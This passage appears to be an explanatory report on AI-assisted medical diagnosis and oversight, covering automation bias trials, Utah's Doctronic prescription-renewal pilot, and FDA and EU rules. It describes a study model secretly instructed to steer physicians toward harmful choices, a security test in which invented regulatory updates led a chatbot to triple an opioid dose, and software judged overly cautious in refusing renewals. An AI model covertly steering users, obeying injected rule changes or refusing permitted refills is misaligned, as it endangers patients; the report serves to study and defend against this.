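In the first experiment, the physicians' choices would have made the labels look accurate to anyone who compared recovery rates without accounting for who had received the drug. The physicians gave the drug to more of the patients labeled highly sensitive, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others.

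That explanation fails for the second experiment, where treatment made no difference. On average, the physicians left only six or seven of the 30 patients in the highly sensitive group untreated, which gave them little evidence about that group. But they treated about 11 of the patients labeled less sensitive and left 19 untreated. That should have been enough to raise doubts, yet they still rated the useless drug at 47.

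In the first experiment, physicians who considered the system more reliable were not measurably more likely to follow its labels when choosing whom to treat. A hospital therefore can't assume that physicians who doubt the system won't be misled by it.

The task was much simpler than medicine. The physicians, recruited online, reported their own profession. They knew only each patient's label and outcome, and nobody had told them that the system might be wrong. In practice, they would know more about each patient, but they would often learn the outcome late, or never learn it because the patient went elsewhere.

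### An adviser that tries to mislead

Barrit and colleagues studied a much harsher situation. Their 225 physicians came from 42 countries and had expertise in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for patients with serious brain conditions. Each physician made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment while consulting the same model under two conditions. The model had hidden instructions to steer the physician towards correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful.

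| Outcome | Model steers towards correct options | Model steers towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions at targeted points (%) | 2 | 49 |
| Correct decisions at targeted points (%) | 83 | 25 |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 did report something unusual. They may have noticed too late to avoid the harmful decision, or they may have vaguely sensed that something was odd without knowing which advice to reject.

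The experiment compares bad steering with good steering, so it can't show how many harmful choices the physicians would have made alone. It also provides little evidence of how often an ordinary system would mislead them, because a doctor agent that has adopted a colleague's mistake has no hidden instruction to defend it at every turn. The preprint, posted on 7 October 2026, is best read as a test of whether expertise protects physicians from a system that is set up to mislead them, and in this test expertise mostly failed to protect them.

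Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience gave physicians no clear protection, but *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. The two findings can both be true, because Columbia's comparison includes people who have barely practiced, while everyone in Barrit's neurocritical care experiment was already a physician. The adviser in Barrit's experiment was also arguing for a harmful goal.

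### Does an explanation help?

Xu, a researcher at Columbia, suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence. If so, explanations could protect experts but mislead novices.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested advice from GPT-4 on 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The other groups each received GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

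| Advice | Model's first diagnosis correct (%) | Radiologists' gain over no advice (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75 | 5.0 | 25.0–30.6 |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65 | 2.5 | 63.3–80.0 |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30.4 |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the model's explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

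Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little more than a diagnosis.

Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since asking for reasoning also made the model more accurate. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. This check discarded many of the cases where advice could make a difference. An analysis that kept them and adjusted for the model's correctness still favored reasoning, so the benefit may be real, though its size is uncertain.

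In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the correct one was lower down, yet the radiologists usually gave the first. Top-5 accuracy can therefore overstate how much a list helps physicians. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages physicians from thinking of others. The study counts any diagnosis that matches the model's as following the model, so some radiologists may have made the same mistakes unaided.

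Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a sharper trade-off in 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations improved the students' decisions when the algorithm was right and worsened them when it was wrong. This fits Xu's account of novices. A trial in which the system is usually right can therefore show a benefit from explanations even though they make the system's errors more persuasive.

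### Combining opinions instead of exchanging them

In all these trials, one side tries to inform or persuade the other. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, instead collected physicians' and models' diagnoses separately and combined them with a formula. They used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases without seeing the physicians' answers.

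The researchers first matched different names for the same disease. They then gave each diagnosis $d$ a score:

$$S(d) = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{r_i(d)}$$

Here $r_i(d)$ is the position of diagnosis $d$ on the list from physician or model $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight that reflects that physician's or model's accuracy on other cases. A diagnosis receives the full weight if it is ranked first on a list, half if it is second, a third if it is third, and nothing if it is missing.

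In the earlier case of the man with the heart attack, the physician might list acid reflux first and heart attack second. The model, which has seen only the symptoms and test results, might list heart attack, unstable angina and acid reflux, in that order. If both have a weight of 1, heart attack scores 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 and reflux scores 1 + 1/3 = 1.33, so the combined list puts heart attack first.

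Now suppose the model reads the physician's opinion and copies the ranking. Reflux then scores 2 and heart attack scores 1, because the same formula has counted one person's mistake twice. With five agents that had all read the same note, it could count the mistake six times.

Separate opinions helped in the study because physicians and models made different errors. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Adding one physician improved the accuracy of every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. When both were wrong, two models were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a physician and a model were.

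The models are now old, and the best of them gained least from a physician's help, so the benefit may be smaller with current models. The cases came from an educational platform, so they may include more puzzles and fewer common complaints than ordinary practice. Zöller and colleagues also did not show the combined list to a physician responsible for a patient. They leave to future experiments whether such a list would change the physician's decision, which automation bias could also affect.

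When a physician and the AI system keep their opinions separate and a formula receives only their lists of diagnoses, what the physician found during an examination is left out. The two still need to exchange findings after both have recorded a first answer.

Recorded first answers can also help decide when a second person should join. Zöller and colleagues mention an arrangement in which this happens only when the first physician and the models disagree. But if the models read the physician's opinion first and adopt it, no one will see a disagreement, and the second person won't be brought in.

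### What final approval can catch

Physicians are most likely to catch an error that conflicts with something they already know or can easily look up. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the system's output stated that a patient had a fever. One participant pointed out that the case description did not mention a fever, and the system corrected its output to say that the recorded temperature of 99.6°F was below the threshold for fever.

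Physicians who reject a wrong diagnosis may still not find the right one, and they sometimes reject correct diagnoses too. By a rough estimate, the model was right in 80 of every 100 cases and wrong in 20. The radiologists who saw the model's reasoning rejected about 14 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, but also between five and seven of the 80 right ones. To match the model's accuracy, they would have had to correct at least that many of the 14 errors they caught. They evidently did not, since Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

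A physician's approval is a weaker check when the physician never saw the evidence against the diagnosis. In the simulated Hirschsprung case, the doctor agent pursued a tumor diagnosis and missed the baby's constipation. A physician reading that transcript would find sensible questions and true answers. To notice the error, they would have to ask what information was missing and preferably talk to the parents.

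The physician who made the original suggestion is badly placed to notice that it misled the system, because the system's agreement gives them another reason to approve the diagnosis. A second physician who examines the patient before reading the first physician's opinion or the system's would be a better check. A legal duty of human oversight does not guarantee this second check, because the same person can suggest the diagnosis and approve it.

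## What oversight do deployments need, and what do the rules require?

Under official US guidance and the EU's AI Act, clinicians should be able to check a system's advice and reject it. Both contain much less about advice that is wrong because the clinician misled the system. To address this, hospitals would have to add their own measures, such as testing a system with mistaken suggestions, recording where each suggestion came from, and sending disputed cases to a second clinician. Utah already lets a multi-agent system renew prescriptions, under an agreement that includes some of these measures.

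### A multi-agent system that renews prescriptions

Doctronic, the company behind the system, runs a free health chatbot and a telehealth clinic. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, although the title includes the word "draft". In its attached proposal, Doctronic calls the software "a multi-agent AI system" but describes the steps of a renewal rather than the role of each agent.

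A patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the photograph and checks Surescripts, a network for electronic prescriptions, for anything more recent. It then asks the patient about their condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and follow-up blood tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It can approve a refill for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners.

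Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than diagnosing a patient, but the software still has to assess whether the patient's condition has changed, and much of that assessment depends on what the patient tells it.

Physicians check less as the program grows. Utah approved a similar arrangement for Nolla Health, whose app began prescribing eight acne creams and gels on 5 October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

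| Physician review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla Health acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| After it has gone out | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Samples only | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law strictly permits software to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has indicated that it will not intervene.

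Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

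The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician joined only when the first had hesitated, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they were checking decisions the software had already made, so automation bias may have influenced them. Utah has since begun an independent review.

The physicians considered the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to approve, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Tuning can also introduce human error, because if the physicians are wrong about a refusal, the adjusted system will repeat their mistake with later patients.

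Opinions differ on Utah's AI prescription renewal program. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, calls the safeguards meaningful. The state's medical licensing board demanded the program's suspension in April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the program only after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. HealthDay reports that Utah kept the program but removed two drugs from the list.

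One newer pilot comes closer to diagnosis. Software from Expect Fitness uses a patient's questionnaire to assign a diagnosis code for a pelvic floor disorder, then drafts an exercise plan (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Physical therapists review the plans in the first phase. Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have also agreed to test AI tools and report their findings to the state, with oversight from outside evaluators (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). It is unclear whether any of these newer tools use several agents.

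### What a security test found

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard misled Doctronic's public chatbot in a test by giving it invented regulatory updates. The chatbot treated them as fact. It then tripled the usual dose of an opioid painkiller, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and repeated false claims about vaccines.

Mindgard tested the public chatbot, not the Utah renewal program, and has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for finding such weaknesses (MedCity News, 2026). Doctronic replied that its programs exclude controlled substances whatever a conversation contains, and that a physician reviews prescriptions outside Utah. In its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that the test had identified potential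 vulnerabilities but concluded that the program's limits make harm to typical users much less likely. About three months after the program launched, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state.

The ban on controlled substances is a good defence against the most alarming result if, as Doctronic claims, it holds whatever a user types. It doesn't protect against false information about a permitted drug. A patient taking a blood thinner may not mention recent bleeding because they don't connect it with the drug. The identity check and the photograph wouldn't reveal the bleeding, since they confirm only who the patient is and what a clinician prescribed.

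Axios also points out that a user could manipulate the medical summary the chatbot produces. A physician who relies on that summary may mistake the user's false claim for a finding from the system.

### Which systems does the FDA regulate?

US law treats some clinical decision support as a medical device, which the FDA regulates, and exempts the rest. The agency explains the boundary in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets four conditions in the law, all of which a product must meet to be exempt:

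- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct their judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

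The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth condition identify the information their software needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software. Its output should alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

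A system that diagnosed the man with the heart attack would therefore almost certainly be a device, because the decision is urgent. It would also be a device if an agent interpreted the electrocardiogram trace directly, though software can use a clinician's written report of the trace and remain exempt. A system that helps a physician think through an unexplained anemia might qualify for the exemption, but software that gives its recommendations to patients does not.

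Under the guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that presents a single diagnosis for the clinician to review, provided that alternative diagnoses are highly improbable and the software meets the other conditions. This could be a problem in a multi-agent system, because once several agents have adopted a clinician's mistaken suggestion, the system may rate the alternatives as improbable only because of that suggestion.

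The FDA's advice on input data comes closest to covering a clinician's own error. But "probably acid reflux" is neither missing nor corrupted, and it wouldn't look unexpected in a patient with chest pain. The four conditions also don't mention products that contain several agents. To review the basis of a diagnosis, a physician would need to know that the specialist agent agreed only after reading the physician's own remark. It seems reasonable to count this as part of the basis, but the conditions don't specify this.

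### What does the EU require, and when?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 doesn't require the overseers to be different people from those who supplied the information.

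Article 14 is therefore aimed at clinicians who rely too much on the system, and it doesn't mention systems that defer too much to clinicians. Article 15 is more relevant to that problem because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. This could cover a mistaken suggestion, and perhaps an agent that misleads another, but the Act has no separate rules for agents within one product.

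None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, as the law firm Cobalt explains. An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to a separate list of uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, so a hospital that buys a triage tool should check which date applies.

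EU device law still applies in the meantime. The European Commission has proposed making it the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), so the relationship between the two sets of rules may change before 2028.

### Testing with people who are wrong

The benchmarks in the Utah agreement track how often Doctronic's software approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human review. They also cover technical failures, speed and patient satisfaction. None of them measures what happens when a patient or clinician gives the software wrong information.

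A hospital could fill this gap by adapting the experiments described earlier. Before using a diagnostic system, it could run the same cases with no suggestion, a correct suggestion, a plausible wrong one, and an irrelevant remark as a control. For the man with the heart attack, the wrong suggestion would be acid reflux. Some suggestions should come with reasons, some should be in the medical record before the case begins, and some should be repeated. The hospital should report corrigibility and resilience separately, because a single average could hide the fact that a system agrees with every suggestion.

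The number of cases limits what such a test can establish. Suppose the system rejects the wrong suggestion in all $n$ test cases. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no failures in 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be 3%. By the same calculation, even if physicians had found no serious error among the first 250 patients in the first stage of the Doctronic program, the rate of serious errors could have been as high as 1.2%. It could have been higher still among patients who give wrong information, if few of the 250 did so.

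Deployed systems need repeated testing. Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy told Axios that preventing attacks takes several layers of defence and continuous testing. The same should hold for honest mistakes, since a new model or a changed instruction can alter how easily wrong input misleads a system. A hospital would be wise to repeat its tests after every such change.

### Recording where a suggestion came from

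Suppose the system has passed its tests and is in use. The physician treating the man with the heart attack types "probably reflux" into it, and both agents adopt the suggestion.

The Utah agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point and make the logs available for review. DxDirector-7B, developed by Xu and colleagues, goes further by marking each diagnostic step as the work of either the model or the physician, so that someone investigating a misdiagnosis can see who did what. The EU also requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

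A multi-agent system needs a more detailed record, because the author of a step may not be the source of the idea in it. The log for this patient might look like the following, though the format is illustrative and not an existing standard.

| Event | Leading diagnosis | Where the diagnosis came from |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agent assesses the symptoms and first tests | Heart attack | Doctor agent |
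| Physician types a remark | Acid reflux | Physician |
| Doctor agent reads the remark | Acid reflux | Physician |
| Specialist agent reads the doctor agent's summary | Acid reflux | Physician, through the doctor agent |

An ordinary transcript would show three opinions in favor of reflux, while this log shows that all three trace back to one person. Few physicians would read a full log during a shift, so the system should put the important part next to the diagnosis: "Both agents changed or formed their view after your suggestion."

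The log isn't proof that the remark caused the change. If a normal blood test result arrived at the same time, the doctor agent might have changed its diagnosis anyway. Recording every suggestion under a clinician's name could also make clinicians less willing to share tentative ideas, and the system would then lose good advice along with bad. Hospitals could reduce this risk by using the log to improve the system rather than to discipline staff, though a court might still ask for the log.

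### Who may change the rules, and who settles a dispute?

The physician's remark should affect only this patient. In Mindgard's test, by contrast, the chatbot accepted a user's text as a change to its medical rules. A system should treat such text as a claim about the case, never as a new standing instruction. Telling the model to keep the two apart is a weak safeguard, because a language model receives both as text and can confuse them. Important limits are safer in ordinary software that the model can't alter.

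Under the Utah agreement, Doctronic may renew only the drugs on the list, must keep its testing systems separate from those in use, and needs the state's written approval to amend its plan. A hospital could control changes to each agent's instructions in a similar way. One named person would propose a change, another would approve it, and the hospital would rerun the tests that feed the agents wrong suggestions before the change took effect.

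Oversight is easier if the hospital controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems governed by one organization, systems in which several organizations deploy agents under shared rules, and open environments without a central authority. An organization that governs the whole system can inspect and change everything. A hospital that rents its specialist agent from a company may not even see that agent's instructions, so its contract would have to give it access to the logs and advance notice of changes. Reid and colleagues focus on exchanges between agents, so applying their distinction to clinicians' suggestions is an inference.

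Deployments also need a way to refer disputed cases to a physician. Doctronic's software refers a renewal request to a physician if it finds conflicting information, such as a more recent prescription with a different dose. Pharmacists can also send any renewal to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. In the heart attack case, the doctor agent's first diagnosis conflicts with its second, so the system should show both and alert a second physician. Meanwhile, staff should continue the usual tests for chest pain, because waiting for a referral could harm the patient.

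*The 5R's of large language model-assisted diagnosis*, by Barish, Auerbach and Ranji (2026), advises hospital physicians to avoid language models in time-sensitive emergencies. In less urgent cases, it recommends that they begin with their own reasoning, summarize the patient's condition for the model, and check its claims against a trusted source. If the model agrees with them entirely, they should ask it to argue against their leading diagnosis. Barish and colleagues based this proposal on research into clinical reasoning and have not tested it in a trial.

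Their advice on the summary could work against their other advice. They recommend highlighting the features that support or contradict the working diagnosis. Their sample summary leaves out the working diagnosis for the current illness but mentions a history of heart failure and three days of antibiotics and diuretics. A model could easily infer from these that the physician suspects pneumonia and worsening heart failure. In their illustrative case, the model still suggests the right answer, a lung reaction to a cancer drug, but a model that defers more readily might not. Deleting the diagnosis is therefore not enough to keep the physician's opinion from the model, because the summary must still include the treatments to show that the patient hasn't improved on them, which is an important clue.

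### Reviewing what went wrong

Suppose nobody catches the error, and the man goes home and returns the next day with severe heart damage. Someone then has to connect this outcome with the earlier consultation. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but it may never find out if a patient goes to a different hospital. A diagnostic system would need a routine way to check what happened to at least a sample of its patients.

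Random checks alone are unlikely to find a rare error quickly. If physicians review a random share $f$ of cases and $k$ of the cases contain the same error, the chance that at least one of these is in the sample is

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

With a 10% sample, the error has to affect 22 patients before this chance reaches 90%, and with a 5% sample, 45 patients. The reviewing physician must then recognize the error, and the trials of physicians give little reason to assume that will happen. It would be better to review every case in which an agent changed its leading diagnosis after a person's remark, plus a random sample to catch other problems.

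To investigate the heart attack case, the hospital could rerun it several times with the physician's remark and several times without it. If the system diagnoses a heart attack only when the remark is missing, the remark probably caused the wrong diagnosis. If it diagnoses reflux either way, the agents may have missed a test result, and warning physicians that their suggestions can mislead the system would not fix that. The hospital can then add the case to the tests it runs before the next change to the system.

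Outsiders also need a way to report problems. Mindgard says it alerted Doctronic's support team in January 2026 and received an automated message two days later stating that the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed that ticket too. A warning about patient safety should reach a person who can investigate it and, if necessary, suspend the system.

### Who is responsible when each relied on the other?

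In the heart attack case, the system changed its diagnosis because of the physician's input, and the physician then approved the diagnosis because the system agreed. Each seems to have had a reason to rely on the other, but software can't lose a license or pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on people and organizations.

Barish and colleagues state the traditional view that the physician is ultimately responsible for medical decisions. The Utah agreement places more of the burden on the company, Doctronic, which is fully responsible for monitoring and operating its software and must cover claims against the state offices that signed the agreement. Patients keep their right to seek legal remedies, but the licensing authority will not take action against a physician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. Nolla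 Health's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes them.

This protection makes sense if the named physician took no part in the decision. But it raises the question of why the physician is named at all, since a patient or pharmacist might reasonably assume that the physician had checked the prescription.

The protection would not apply to the physician in the heart attack case, who examined the man, suggested reflux and approved the diagnosis. It seems fairer to divide responsibility among those who could have prevented the error than to assign it all to the last person who approved the diagnosis, although this is an argument, not a statement of the law. The physician could have repeated the troponin test. The developer could have shown that both agents were following the physician's suggestion. The hospital could have tested the system with mistaken suggestions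 before buying it, and asked a second physician to approve the diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues' labels would help establish some of these facts, but they don't show who influenced each step, only who carried it out. The final diagnosis would be labeled as the model's even though the physician suggested it. How much blame the physician deserves also depends on what the screen displayed. A physician who approved the reflux diagnosis after reading that both agents had followed the suggestion ignored a warning. If the screen called the result an independent analysis, much of the fault lies with the developer, and with the hospital if its tests had already revealed the problem.
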